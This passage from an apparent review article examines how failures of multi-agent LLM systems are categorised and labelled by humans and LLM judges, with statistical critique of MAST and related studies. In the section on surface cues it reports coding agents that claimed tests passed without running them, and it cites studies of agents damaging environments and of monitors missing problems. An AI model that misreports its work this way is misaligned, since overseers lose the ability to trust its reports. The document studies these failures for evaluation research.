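The April version takes the low correlations between categories as evidence that they "capture distinct aspects" of failure. The March version reported higher correlations, but called them "not particularly strong" and suggested that one failure may set off another. However, it found a correlation of 0.95 between conversation reset and information withholding, two modes with quite different definitions. At that level, almost every trace with one label also had the other.

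Such a large change within about five weeks is a reason for caution. The list of modes stayed the same, so the traces, the labels or the calculation must have changed. By April the team had added traces from OpenManus and Magentic-One. An LLM judge also produced most of the labels in both versions, so the correlations partly reflect how it assigns labels. The team warns that an automated annotator might confuse modes with similar symptoms.

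Even with perfect data, a low correlation wouldn't show that two categories are distinct. Imagine 100 runs, 20 of which contain the planner's mistake described above. The annotators can't tell whether to call it information withholding or ignored input, so they toss a coin each time and give ten runs each label. No run has both. The correlation between the two labels is then

(0 − 0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.9) ≈ −0.11

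which looks like good evidence for two separate failure modes. In fact the labels are two names for the same observation, and the correlation is low because the annotators use one *instead of* the other.

Correlations can also understate overlap when one label is rare. Suppose information withholding occurs in 2% of runs and step repetition in 50%, and every run with withholding also has repetition. The correlation is only 0.14, because most runs with repetition have no withholding. Two labels can reach a correlation of 1 only if they are equally common. Random labelling errors also pull correlations towards zero, so unreliable categories can appear more distinct than reliable ones.

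A high correlation between two categories doesn't prove that they duplicate each other. If losing the conversation history often makes agents repeat steps, the labels for these two failures will correlate strongly, but a developer would still want to know about both.

A table of disagreements would be more useful than a correlation matrix. It would show what one annotator marked for every trace where the other marked information withholding. If the first often chose ignored input instead, the boundary between those two modes is unclear. Ten traces are far too few for this, since most pairs of modes would never come up.

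### Is overlap a defect?

Failure categories can overlap often without much disagreement among annotators. In the final labels from Luan and colleagues, 439 of the 536 runs have task-constraint violations and 466 have inconsistencies between plan, action and outcome, so at least 369 runs must have both. Yet the original annotators agreed fairly well on each of these categories, with kappas of about 0.7. Agreement was by far the worst for repeated or stalled progress, which appears in far fewer runs.

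When two annotators both mark the same two labels, the run most likely had both problems. The failed login on AppWorld is an example, since both agents contributed to it. Forcing annotators to pick one label would make the data tidier but hide part of what happened. When one annotator marks the first label and the other marks the second, the definitions may be unclear and need rewriting, or the log may lack the evidence to decide and need more detail.

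Even when annotators agree on the overlap, a label that applies to 87% of failures doesn't help much in telling them apart. Almost any failed run breaks some requirement of its task, so recording a task-constraint violation adds little beyond the fact that the run failed. Luan and colleagues call their categories observable symptoms, not causes, so a label can be correct and still leave the cause unknown.

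One compromise is to record a primary label along with any others that apply. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), a study of systems in which a model can consult a stronger one, does this with MAST's 14 modes. A human and an LLM judge chose the same primary label in 35 of 40 runs. The secondary labels keep detail that a single label would lose. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, verification failures were common in every version of the system, but where an outside rule decided when to consult the stronger model, many runs also showed agents ignoring each other's input.

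But a primary label can mean different things. Luan and colleagues define it as the best-supported sign of where to intervene, and say it need not be the unique root cause. This may explain why unresolved runtime conditions are the most common primary category, at 38%, although two other categories appear in far more runs. A tool error is easy to identify and suggests an obvious next step. Someone who took the primary category to mean the most serious or earliest failure could reasonably get a different ranking from the same runs.

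Other datasets handle the same ambiguity in opposite ways. The guidelines for *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) require annotators to name a single responsible agent even if several made mistakes or none made an obvious one. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) keeps several annotators' views of each run and their reasons, on the grounds that people with different ideas of the right strategy may reasonably disagree about which steps caused the failure.

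## Language models as annotators of failed runs

The LLM judge that produced most of MAST's labels is o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in late 2024. It reads each trace along with the definitions and worked examples, and marks each of the 14 failure modes as present or absent. Cemri and colleagues report an average cost of $1.80 per trace. At that price, labeling the 1,642 traces in MAD cost about $3,000, while human annotators would have needed about 3,000 hours.

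The team tested the judge against human labels, with and without the worked examples.

| | Accuracy | Recall | Precision | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without examples | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| With examples | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.77 |

Recall is the share of the humans' labels that the judge also gave, and precision is the share of the judge's labels that the humans also gave.

The March 2025 version is unclear about how many traces this test used. The introduction gives the number as ten, but a later section describes using the third agreement round, which had five. Five or ten traces make 70 or 140 yes-or-no decisions. Most of these were "no", so the improvement in recall from 0.62 to 0.77 amounts to two or three extra correct labels. The examples also came from the same frameworks as the test traces, so they might help less on an unfamiliar system.

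### What 94% accuracy means for a rare failure mode

The base rate of about 16% mentioned earlier follows from the scores in the second row. Call it *b*. The judge finds 0.77*b* of the true labels and misses 0.23*b*. One in six of its own labels is wrong, so for every five correct labels it gives one false one, which adds 0.154*b*. The missed and false labels together must make up the 6% of decisions that the judge got wrong:

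0.23*b* + 0.154*b* = 0.06, so *b* ≈ 0.156

A judge that answered "no" every time would therefore have been about 84% accurate without finding a single failure.

The false-positive rate is the share of truly absent modes that the judge marks as present. Here it is 0.154 × 0.156 / 0.844, or about 2.8%, compared with nearly 6% without the examples. Even a rate this low produces many false labels for a rare mode, because the mode is absent from almost every run. If a mode were truly present in 10 of 1,000 runs, the judge would find about 8 of the real cases and add about 28 false ones. It would report the mode in 3.6% of runs instead of 1%, and about four in five of those labels would be wrong.

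The table repeats this calculation for other modes, on the assumption that recall and the false-positive rate are the same for all of them.

| Runs that truly have the mode | Runs in which the judge reports it | Judge's labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.6% | 79% |
| 5% | 6.6% | 41% |
| 16% | 15% | 16% |
| 50% | 40% | 4% |

A judge like this makes the differences in frequency between failure modes look smaller than they are. It overestimates how often a mode occurs if the mode is present in fewer than about 11% of runs, and underestimates how often the more common ones occur.

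The two error rates are also uncertain. If the test had ten traces and the decisions were independent, the 95% confidence intervals are about 56% to 90% for recall and 1% to 8% for the false-positive rate. With five traces, both intervals are wider.

### Correcting the reported rates

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Rogan and Gladen published a correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for LLM judges. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in two steps. The judge's positive answers are either correct or false, so

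reported rate = recall × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (reported rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

For a mode that o1 labels in 3.6% of runs, this gives (0.036 − 0.029) / (0.77 − 0.029), or about 1%. The answer depends heavily on the false-positive rate. If that rate were 1%, the corrected figure would be 3.4%, and if it were 4%, the figure would be below zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that when recall is not much higher than the false-positive rate, the denominator is close to zero and small errors in either rate become large errors in the result.

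The correction needs a calibration set, a separate sample of runs labelled by humans, and it treats those labels as the truth. It also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same in the calibration set as in the runs to be corrected, which researchers can rarely check. For example, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to decide whether points from two reviewers were similar. The calibration set had 164 pairs, none of which came from two human reviewers. The researchers applied the correction to 65,704 pairs, including pairs from two human reviewers, and call the assumption that the error rates carry over "plausible but untested".

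There is good evidence that one pair of error rates does not fit every failure mode in MAST. Cemri and colleagues' 400 runs with open models contain only two labels of information withholding. If the same judge labelled those runs, as seems likely, a false-positive rate of 2.9% should have produced about 11 false labels even if the failure never happened. The correction would give a true rate of −3%. Step repetition was labelled in 96 of 100 runs of ChatDev with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. A judge with a recall of 77% would label only about 77% of runs even if the failure occurred in all of them, and the correction gives a true rate of 126%.

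So o1's error rates must vary between failure modes. It seems to have a very high threshold for reporting information withholding and a low one for step repetition. The estimate that four in five labels are wrong is therefore a warning about rare modes in general and can't be applied to any particular one.

Correcting the MAST rates would require separate error rates for each mode, and measuring these takes a lot of human annotation. To find 30 true cases of a mode that occurs in 1% of runs, annotators would have to read about 3,000 randomly chosen traces. They could read far fewer by checking only the runs that the judge labels with that mode. This would show how many of those labels are wrong, but not how many cases the judge missed.

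### Failures that leave no mark in the final answer

A judge can only use the evidence in its prompt. In *MAESTRO*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when most of that evidence is missing. They ran three multi-agent systems on question-answering tasks. GPT-4o-mini classified the failures with the help of signals from the running system, such as stalled execution. Three other models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B) then classified the same failures from the final response and the correct answer, using the same list of failure types.

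The three later judges had trouble recognising timeouts and exceptions, the errors that stop a program. In some runs, one agent found the correct answer, but a second agent, whose job was to revise the plan, kept rejecting it until time ran out. If the judge's prompt includes the correct answer but not the timeout, the judge may mark such a run as a success. These judges are older models, but a stronger model could not detect a timeout missing from its prompt either. MAST's judge is better placed to detect these errors because it reads the whole trace, but only if the framework logs them.

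The judges also disagreed about failures that were visible in the text. When asked a question about an Indian politician, one system apologised that its tools could not determine the person's country. GPT-OSS-120B labelled this an empty prediction, while Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled it a wrong fact.

This disagreement affects MAESTRO's best-known figure, that about 75% of failures were silent, meaning the run ended normally with a plausible but unusable answer. The breakdown lists 48% of failures as missing or underspecified output, 28% as wrong facts, 16% as empty predictions, 6% as exceptions and 2% as timeouts. The 75% appears to be the sum of the first two types, with empty predictions counted as explicit failures. The apology would then be a silent failure according to one judge and an explicit one according to another. Counting all empty predictions as silent would raise the share to about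 91%. Most failures were silent either way, but the exact share depends on labels from GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

Judges often agree much better on whether an answer is wrong than on why. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026), a judge model sorted the reasoning failures of twelve models in eleven languages. Native speakers and two other models checked a sample, and they agreed closely with the judge about which answers were correct (kappas of 0.85 to 0.93) but weakly about the type of failure (0.05 to 0.35). Because the judge applied its tests in a fixed order and gave each failure a single label, rearranging the tests moved the share of the most common failure type across a range of fifty percentage points. MAST avoids this problem when the judge marks each mode separately, but it could arise when a study asks for one primary mode.

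### Newer models as judges

The MAST team (Cemri, Pan and colleagues) no longer relies only on o1 and uses GPT-5 in a tutorial for its annotation tool. The published kappa of 0.77 was measured for o1 with a particular prompt, and GPT-5 will have different error rates, which could well be lower. A database from Stanford AIMS Lab, *MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy)*, still provides the o1 labels for 1,242 traces, in a table that marks each failure mode as present or absent. Anyone who uses that table as ground truth will be treating o1's mistakes as correct labels.

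*Ask Your Advisor* comes closest to testing a 2026 model on MAST's own modes. It used Gemini 3.1 Pro to pick the primary failure mode in 40 failed runs, and a human agreed with 35 of the choices. Across the four groups of ten runs, agreement ranged from seven to all ten, a spread that could easily be chance. The result is encouraging, since there are 14 modes to choose from. But picking the main failure in a run is a different task from deciding whether each of the 14 modes occurred. The study also gave Gemini only failed runs, so we can't tell how often it would report failures in a successful one.

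Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026), in *MASIF*, used the same model, with their own labels, on 1,048 traces from the MAST data and 780 others. They were looking for small errors that did not decide a run's outcome, such as a failed tool call that an agent then worked around. Two people audited 45 of the traces. Both accepted 64 of the 73 errors that Gemini had reported there, and there were none that both rejected. They also found 21 errors that Gemini had missed. If all 94 errors are real, Gemini found about 78% of them, almost the same recall as o1 had on MAST. The two tasks are too different for a real comparison, but in both cases the judge's reports of errors were more reliable than its failures to report them.

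People find it hard to spot such errors too. Only five of the 21 missed errors were found by both auditors independently. Gemini's precision may also look better than it was, because it is easier to accept an error that has already been pointed out than to find it in a long log.

*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports a larger test of a judge against humans, using its own scheme of failure modes for agents. Two separate panels of three people labelled 182 failed runs and agreed at a pooled kappa of 0.66. The best version of the judge reached 0.51 against the human labels. Changes to the prompt had large and surprising effects. For the mode "agent timeout", the original short definition gave a kappa of 0.48. When the researchers wrote an elaborate instruction to prioritise that mode, the judge stopped assigning it and kappa fell to zero. Asking about each mode in a separate call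 required twelve times as many calls and also worked worse than asking about them together.

A language-model judge can appear more reliable than human experts. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts labelled whether agents had made up values during a task. They agreed with one another at a kappa of only 0.40, but the judge agreed with their majority vote at 0.71. The researchers attribute this to the majority vote averaging out differences in how strict each expert is. This is plausible, but it also makes the comparison unfair to the experts, because a single expert would probably agree better with the majority than with another expert. The judge's 0.71 should be compared with a single expert's agreement with the majority.

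### Surface cues and shared blind spots

Several of the errors that Gemini missed in the MASIF audit came from long software-repair logs in which an agent wrote that tests had passed when it had not run them, or carried on as if it had changed code that was still the same. The agent's statement is easy to find and looks like evidence of success. To see that a claim about passing tests is false, the judge has to check the earlier log and find that no tests were run. When Huang and colleagues had three other models label 90 of the traces as well, the four judges agreed most on errors with explicit evidence, such as a malformed tool call.

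*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found a similar pattern with coding agents. Three models agreed well with human annotators about whether an agent had read certain files, damaged its environment or used up its resources. They did worse on whether it had followed its instructions, because that meant tracking every action in a long log.

MAST's failure modes differ in the same way. A judge can see step repetition by comparing two nearby messages. To recognise information withholding, it must work out what one agent knew, what another agent needed and that no message passed between them. This difficulty may partly explain the very low count of information withholding in the open-model runs. A judge may also miss verification failures, since a confident report from a verifier agent could persuade it as easily as it persuaded the other agents.

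Judges may also make the same errors as the systems they grade. If an agent makes a chemistry mistake because its model learned something false, a judge built on a similar model may have learned the same thing and miss the mistake. GPT-4o produced many of the traces in the MAST data, and the judge, o1, comes from the same company. Comparing the judge with human annotators should reveal such errors, but ten traces could contain very few of them.

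Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) used four models as judges (two GPT-6 models, GPT-5.5 and o3) to find the first mistake in 47 failed runs. The judges fell into two groups, with the GPT-6 models agreeing with each other far more often than with the rest. One group tended to place the mistake early, while the other placed it late or reported no mistake. The paper concludes that the four judges effectively gave two opinions, and that agreement within a group overstates how reliable the labels are.

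A judge may also be too lenient towards its own model. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) found no sign of this among agents that trade with one another. Of the 13 models in the study, the one that also served as the judge had the highest rate of flagged behaviour, at 38%. This is evidence against simple favouritism, although the model may have behaved even worse than its own labels indicate.

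The same study had judges from two other model families repeat the whole analysis. They agreed with the original labels in 93% and 94% of all cases, but in only about 73% to 75% of the flagged cases. All three judges flagged 192 cases, at least two flagged 271, and at least one flagged 428, so the count more than doubles if one judge's flag is enough. In *Grounded Deliberations Help Multi-Robot Teams Collaborate on High-Stakes Tasks* (2026), two judges agreed in 80% of 360 runs on whether wrong reasoning was to blame, but their kappa was just 0.17.

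In the worst case, a judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge that monitored a commercial system for multi-step transactions. The judge caught two of the nine kinds of problem that humans had confirmed, mainly faults visible within a single turn, and it flagged nothing in one set of 100 rounds. When the reported rate of a problem is zero, researchers cannot calculate the true rate unless they know how often the judge misses that kind of problem. To measure that, people have to read runs that the judge passed.

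## How the mix of failures changes with framework, model and task

The most often quoted MAST percentages come from Cemri and colleagues' MAD dataset (also called MAST-Data), which contains 1,642 traces, mostly labelled by an LLM. The traces cover seven frameworks, five models and eight benchmarks, and some frameworks contribute far more traces than others.

| Framework | Tasks | Models | Traces | Share of pool |
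|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG2 | Mathematics problems, exam questions | GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude | 597 | 36% |
| MetaGPT | Small programs | GPT-4o, Claude, Qwen, CodeLlama | 430 | 26% |
| ChatDev | Small programs | GPT-4o, Qwen, CodeLlama | 330 | 20% |
| Magentic-One | Questions for general-purpose assistants | GPT-4o | 195 | 12% |
| HyperAgent, AppWorld, OpenManus | Different for each | GPT-4o or Claude | 30 each | 5% |

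The March 2025 pool was much more even than the October one, with about 30 traces from each of five frameworks. HyperAgent and AppWorld made up two-fifths of the March pool but less than 4% of the October pool. The overall shares of the three failure categories also differed between the two pools.

| Version | Traces | System design | Inter-agent misalignment | Task verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
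| March 2025 | 151 | 37% | 31% | 31% |
| April 2025 | Over 200 | 42% | 37% | 21% |
| October 2025 | 1,642 | 44% | 32% | 24% |

Each pooled share in this table is an average over systems, weighted by the number of labels each system has. If misalignment makes up 12% of the labels for one system and 35% for another, the pooled figure can be anything in between, depending on how many runs of each the researchers include. The table is therefore not evidence of a trend in how multi-agent systems fail.

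The labels changed too. The percentages in the March chart are all multiples of 1/382 and those in the April chart are multiples of 1/601, so the charts presumably show 382 and 601 labels. If so, "ignored other agent's input" fell from 18 labels to one, and incorrect verification fell from 52 to 40. Adding traces can't remove labels, so the team must have relabelled or replaced some of the original traces. MetaGPT's success rate on the programming tasks also fell, from 66% in the March version to 40% in the April one.

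A category can keep the same share of failures while the mix within it changes. Inter-agent misalignment was close to 32% in both March and October. Within that category, information withholding fell from 6% of all labels to less than 1%, and reasoning-action mismatch rose from about 8% to 13%.

The copy of the labels in the Stanford AIMS Lab database is a poor source for comparing the systems directly. It lacks the 400 runs with open models, and its average label rates for AppWorld, OpenManus and HyperAgent are identical, at 37 labels in 30 traces. MetaGPT with Claude has 244 labels in 100 traces. ChatDev and MetaGPT with GPT-4o each have one set of 30 traces and one of 100, and each has 281 labels in total, which is exactly 37 + 244. These matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence. The database may have assigned labels by trace number within each set, regardless of which system produced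 the trace.

### Two frameworks and two models on the same tasks

Cemri and colleagues found that the systems they studied failed in different ways. AppWorld often stopped too early, OpenManus tended to repeat steps, and HyperAgent both repeated steps and verified its work incorrectly. AppWorld has no fixed workflow, so its agents may find it harder to tell when they have finished. But the systems also worked on different tasks, and HyperAgent used a different model, so the comparison doesn't show how much the framework contributed.

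The runs with open models allow a better comparison. Cemri and colleagues gave ChatDev and MetaGPT the same programming tasks, and ran each framework with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and with CodeLlama, an older model from Meta. Each combination had 100 runs. The table shows inter-agent misalignment as a share of all labels.

| | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | CodeLlama |
|---|---|---|
| ChatDev | 12% | 35% |
| MetaGPT | 15% | 24% |

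Replacing Qwen with CodeLlama raised the share by 23 percentage points in ChatDev and by 9 in MetaGPT. The effect of the framework depended on the model. MetaGPT's share was 3 points higher than ChatDev's with Qwen but 11 points lower with CodeLlama. The 3-point difference could easily be chance, since it is about one standard error if MetaGPT's runs had roughly as many labels as ChatDev's. Even so, the difference between the frameworks with Qwen would not have predicted the difference with CodeLlama.

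So a statement such as "ChatDev has fewer coordination failures than MetaGPT" needs to specify both the model and the measure. ChatDev with Qwen had about 35 misalignment labels, 12% of its total, and 96 labels for step repetition. Without the repetition labels, the same 35 would be 18% of the total. Some of the difference between Qwen and CodeLlama may therefore come from how often the agents repeated steps, not from how well they worked together.

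Cemri and colleagues also counted the failures of ChatDev and MetaGPT when both used GPT-4o. MetaGPT had less than half as many system design and misalignment failures as ChatDev, but about 1.5 times as many verification failures. ChatDev may have had fewer verification failures because it has separate phases for testing and reviewing code. These counts are more useful than a single success rate for choosing between the two frameworks, because they suggest that MetaGPT mainly needs better checks.

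The team also compared GPT-4o with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using MetaGPT and the same programming tasks for both. The two models differed mainly in their system design failures. The system's design was the same for both, so if the labels are right, at least some "system design issues" depend on the model. The judge may also have applied the labels differently to the two models.

Ma and colleagues also found that patterns of failure in their systems varied with the model. They argue that these patterns depend, too, on how each architecture interprets partial outputs and passes them on. The results from ChatDev and MetaGPT fit this view, since changing the model had a much larger effect in one framework than in the other.

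### The effect of the task

There is less good evidence on how the task affects the mix of failures. Cemri and colleagues compared AG2 runs on GSM-Plus (school mathematics), OlympiadBench (competition problems) and MMLU (exam questions). They write that inter-agent misalignment was much lower on the school mathematics, but their table shows it was highest there, so either the text or the table must be wrong.

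It is also unclear which models were used. The results table lists GPT-4o for all three benchmarks, but the paper's dataset description lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the school mathematics and GPT-4o-mini for the exam questions. If the description is right, the team changed the model every time they changed the task, so any difference could come from either one. This comparison is best left out of arguments about tasks until someone repeats it with a single model.

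*MASLab* (2025), a shared codebase for testing multi-agent methods, gives a cleaner example with a simpler scheme. It covers AgentVerse, a framework that first has a language model recruit a team by listing a set number of agents in a fixed format. If the format is wrong, the run can end without an answer. With Qwen-2.5-14B as the model throughout, format errors made up 22% of failures on GPQA-Diamond (very hard science questions), 53% on MMLU-Pro (exam questions) and 57% on MATH (competition mathematics). Nearly all the other failures were wrong answers. The GPQA figures add up to 102%, so one contains a small error.

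These percentages are shares of failures, so a higher share of format errors on mathematics does not necessarily mean that Qwen has more trouble with the format there. The shares can differ even if format errors are equally common on every benchmark. Suppose AgentVerse makes a format error in 15% of runs on every benchmark. If it also gives a wrong answer in 50% of runs on a hard benchmark, format errors are 15 of every 65 failures, or 23%. If it gives a wrong answer in only 11% of runs on an easier benchmark, they are 15 of every 26 failures, or 58%. These two shares span almost the whole range in the data, although the model follows the format equally well in both cases.

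*MASLab* selected AgentVerse with this model because the combination was an outlier, so the percentages are not typical of multi-agent systems. But they show that the mix of failures can change greatly between benchmarks even when the framework and model stay the same. A developer who tested only on GPQA-Diamond would probably have worked on answer quality and missed a formatting fault that caused most of the failures on MATH.

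### Failure modes in successful runs

A failure mode's frequency is a poor guide to its importance if the mode is just as common in successful runs. Cemri and colleagues found about 1.0 to 1.1 failure labels per successful run and about 1.35 per failed run, a surprisingly small difference.

But the percentages in the team's comparison imply that each group had only 10 to 20 runs. With 15 runs in each group, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.4 labels per run, which is larger than the difference itself. The evidence on individual modes is even weaker, because some of the modes that appear only in failed runs appear in just one. A mode that occurs once in two groups of equal size has a 50% chance of appearing in the failed group even if it has no effect on the outcome, so this evidence doesn't show that such a mode is fatal.

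The study of IT operations agents by Sebin and colleagues, first posted in December 2025, is a better source because it has 310 runs. The agent had to find the cause of a computer system's outage from alerts, logs and performance data. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026) gives further results for the same three models, apparently from the same runs. In the table below, recall is the share of the true causes that the agent found. The incorrect verification figures are from Jha and colleagues.

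| | Gemini-3-Flash | Kimi-K2 | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 100 | 105 | 105 |
| Average recall | 75.5% | 28.6% | 12.4% |
| Failure modes per failed run | 2.6 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Runs with loss of conversation history | 0% | 7% | 24% |
| Failed runs with incorrect verification | 66% | 83% | 94% |
| Successful runs with incorrect verification | 14% | 43% | 50% |

The weaker models, Kimi and GPT-OSS, had more failure modes per failed run than Gemini. Longer runs don't explain the difference. Gemini averaged about 5.4 million input tokens per run, compared with 1.0 million for Kimi and 0.2 million for GPT-OSS, so if anything it had more opportunities to make mistakes. However, if a language model assigned the failure labels, it could have missed more of the mistakes in Gemini's longer logs.

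Sebin and colleagues describe the failures of GPT-OSS as a "cascading collapse", in which a small early mismatch between reasoning and action leads to further errors. This is plausible, but the counts can't establish it, because MAST labels have no order and five unrelated mistakes would give the same total as a chain of five. Testing the idea would require correcting the first error and checking whether the later ones disappeared.

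The typical failure differed by model. Kimi's typical errors concerned when to stop. Premature termination was 46 percentage points more common in its failed runs than in its successful ones, and "unaware of termination conditions" was 43 points more common. About a quarter of its failed runs derailed, often because a tool returned a minor error and the agent began debugging its own scripts instead of investigating the outage. Gemini tended to find the right signals and then stop without checking its conclusion against them.

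Incorrect verification was much more common in failed runs than in successful ones for all three models, by 52 percentage points for Gemini, 40 for Kimi and 44 for GPT-OSS. The label is much more informative for Gemini, where it multiplies the odds that a run failed by 66/14, or about 4.7. The factor is only about 1.9 for Kimi and GPT-OSS, because the label is also common in their successful runs. The 50% rate in GPT-OSS's successful runs probably rests on very few runs, since that model rarely found the cause at all.

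The association between incorrect verification and failed runs follows partly from the definition. A check that accepts a wrong diagnosis counts as incorrect, but an annotator has much less reason to object to an equally careless check of a correct one. Incorrect verification would therefore be more common in failed runs even if checking had no effect on success. In a fairer test, annotators would judge how thorough each check was without knowing whether the final answer was right.

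Sebin and colleagues describe this mode inconsistently. They call it the strongest predictor of failure and the main example of a fatal flaw, but later list it among the failures from which an agent can recover. They do the same with reasoning-action mismatch. Both descriptions can be partly true, since a mode can raise the risk of failure without making it certain, but a developer can't tell from the conflicting lists which mode to fix first.

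Step repetition is the most frequent failure mode in MAST-Data, but in Gemini's runs it was more common in successes (71%) than in failures (59%), and it was common in both groups for the other models too. Fixing repetition first because it is the most frequent problem might therefore not prevent many failures in this kind of agent.

The two papers share some researchers but explain the repetition differently. Sebin and colleagues regard it as largely good practice, but Jha and colleagues examined repeated tool calls and found no evidence of productive re-analysis. The agent usually retried a failed call without fixing the error. If they are right, most of the repetition was wasteful, though it often didn't prevent the agents from succeeding. The MAST label doesn't distinguish useful repetition from waste.

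Raw counts can also mislead. Jha and colleagues report 86 instances of step repetition for GPT-OSS and 36 for Gemini. But if at least 59% of Gemini's runs showed repetition, 100 runs should contain at least 59 cases, so the 36 may cover only failed runs. In that case, GPT-OSS has a higher count partly because it failed more often, and the comparison is weak evidence of how prone each model is to repeating steps.

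Jha and colleagues also present a chart with 44.2% system design issues, 32.3% inter-agent misalignment and 23.5% task verification, which they describe as the distribution in their own runs. These shares, and those of the 14 individual modes, are identical to the October figures from MAST-Data. Two such different sets of runs would not produce the same percentages, so the chart almost certainly shows the original MAST results. Jha and colleagues then add the system design and task verification shares and argue that their new design eliminates more than two-thirds of the observed failures. The IT operations runs don't support that figure. The comparisons between models don't depend on the chart and are more useful.

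Both papers studied an agent that worked alone, but it still received many labels from the inter-agent category. One of these, reasoning-action mismatch, appeared in 92% of Kimi's failed runs. So a high share of "inter-agent misalignment" doesn't always mean that agents communicated badly.

### Does the arrangement of the agents explain the mix?

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Know the Shape, Find the Fault*, tested whether the arrangement of a system's agents predicts its failure modes. They sorted 851 traces from the MAST data by the type of system that produced them: layered, where work passes from one stage to the next; centralised, with a hub; or shared-pool, where all agents can read a common pool of messages. None of the traces came from a fourth type, decentralised systems.

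Failure mode was strongly associated with how the agents were arranged (χ² = 409.9, p ≈ 10⁻⁷⁰). Information withholding and ignored input were over-represented in layered systems, and verification failures in centralised ones. Systems with a shared pool had a disproportionate share of failures to ask for clarification, derailment and reasoning-action mismatch.

Every layered trace came from ChatDev, every centralised trace from Magentic-One and every shared-pool trace from MetaGPT, so the test can't separate the effect of the arrangement from the effects of other differences between the frameworks, such as their prompts or stopping rules. Magentic-One also worked on different tasks from the other two. The classification itself is debatable, since Cemri and colleagues describe MetaGPT as an assembly line, which would make it layered.

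The tiny p-value shows that the three frameworks have different mixes of failures, but not how different they are. Cramér's V measures the strength of the association between framework and failure type, from 0 to 1. If the traces had two to three labels each on average, V would be about 0.3, which is a moderate association. The test also treats labels from the same trace as independent, so the p-value is probably too small.

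The explanations for these patterns are less well supported than the patterns. Liu and colleagues use MAST's code numbers but misdescribe some of the failures they stand for. They treat code 2.1 as role violations, though in MAST it means a conversation reset, and they describe clarification failures and derailment as "specification violations" and "inconsistency". So when they explain why a shared pool makes agents reinterpret earlier instructions, they are partly explaining failures that the labels don't record.

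To separate the effect of arrangement from that of framework, the researchers built all four arrangements in one codebase and ran each 102 times, with a range of models and deliberately inserted faults. This design is much better, but they used the runs mainly to test whether a program could recognise the arrangement from the log, which it did in 76.5% of cases. They described the failure patterns only as qualitatively consistent with the earlier ones and reported no comparable test. Such a test would provide the most direct evidence on whether arrangement matters.

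They also tested whether an LLM judge labels failures better when it knows the arrangement. The judge received the type of arrangement, a short description of its typical failures, and how often each MAST mode occurred under that arrangement in 400 other MAST traces. The scores below are macro-F1. F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, and macro-F1 averages it over the 14 modes, so a rare mode counts as much as a common one.

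| Traces | Judge | Trace only | With arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAST | gpt-mini | 0.173 | 0.350 |
| MAST | gpt-5.4 | 0.372 | 0.399 |
| Runs with inserted faults | gpt-mini | 0.304 | 0.321 |
| Runs with inserted faults | gpt-5.4 | 0.320 | 0.356 |

On the MAST traces, the extra information doubled the smaller model's score, but knowing the arrangement may not have helped it understand the runs better. The test treats MAST's original labels as correct, and most of those came from o1. Each arrangement corresponds to one framework, so the frequencies show the new judge how often o1 gave each label to that framework. A judge could raise its score just by matching those frequencies.

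The runs with inserted faults are a partial check, because their labels come from the faults themselves and not from o1. On these runs, the smaller model gained only 0.017, about a tenth of its gain on the MAST traces. The larger model gained 0.036, slightly more than on the MAST traces. So the information may have some real value, but the doubling is probably specific to the MAST labels. Separate scores for the arrangement and the frequencies would help settle this. Liu and colleagues set up those variants but report only the combined gain.

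A small statistical model in the same study shows how closely the MAST labels are tied to the framework. Liu and colleagues trained it on those labels, using 17 features of each run, such as the length of the log, the number of lines and a few keywords. It scored 0.490 on new tasks from the same three frameworks, better than gpt-5.4, which read the traces themselves but had no training on the labels. When the researchers trained the model on two frameworks and tested it on the third, its score fell to 0.226, and it mostly predicted the two failure modes that had been most frequent in the training frameworks.

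## Taxonomies generated by language models from large collections of runs

A hand-built list such as MAST can miss failures specific to one task or framework, and people can't read thousands of logs to write a new list for each one. Some researchers therefore have a language model write the categories as well as assign them. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, did this for debates, in which several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own.

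The debates covered finance, medicine, ethics, general knowledge and programming. Most had three, five or seven agents, which ran on open-weight models ranging from Llama-3.2-3B to GPT-OSS-120B. Outside the programming tasks, the agents usually answered alone in the first round and then saw the others' answers, reasons and stated confidence. A standard debate ended when all the agents agreed. If they still disagreed after five rounds, a moderator picked an answer. Of 7,300 debates, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer. The researchers built their taxonomy from the 3,211 of these that lasted more than one round.

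### From debates to categories

GPT-5.4-nano, a small model, condensed each failed debate into an evidence card that described how each agent contributed to the failure and what went wrong from one round to the next. The model then wrote three to eight short tags for each card, gave evidence for each tag, and sorted the tags under six headings: reasoning, communication, consensus, recovery, coordination, and the use of tools and evidence. A program merged tags with nearly the same wording.

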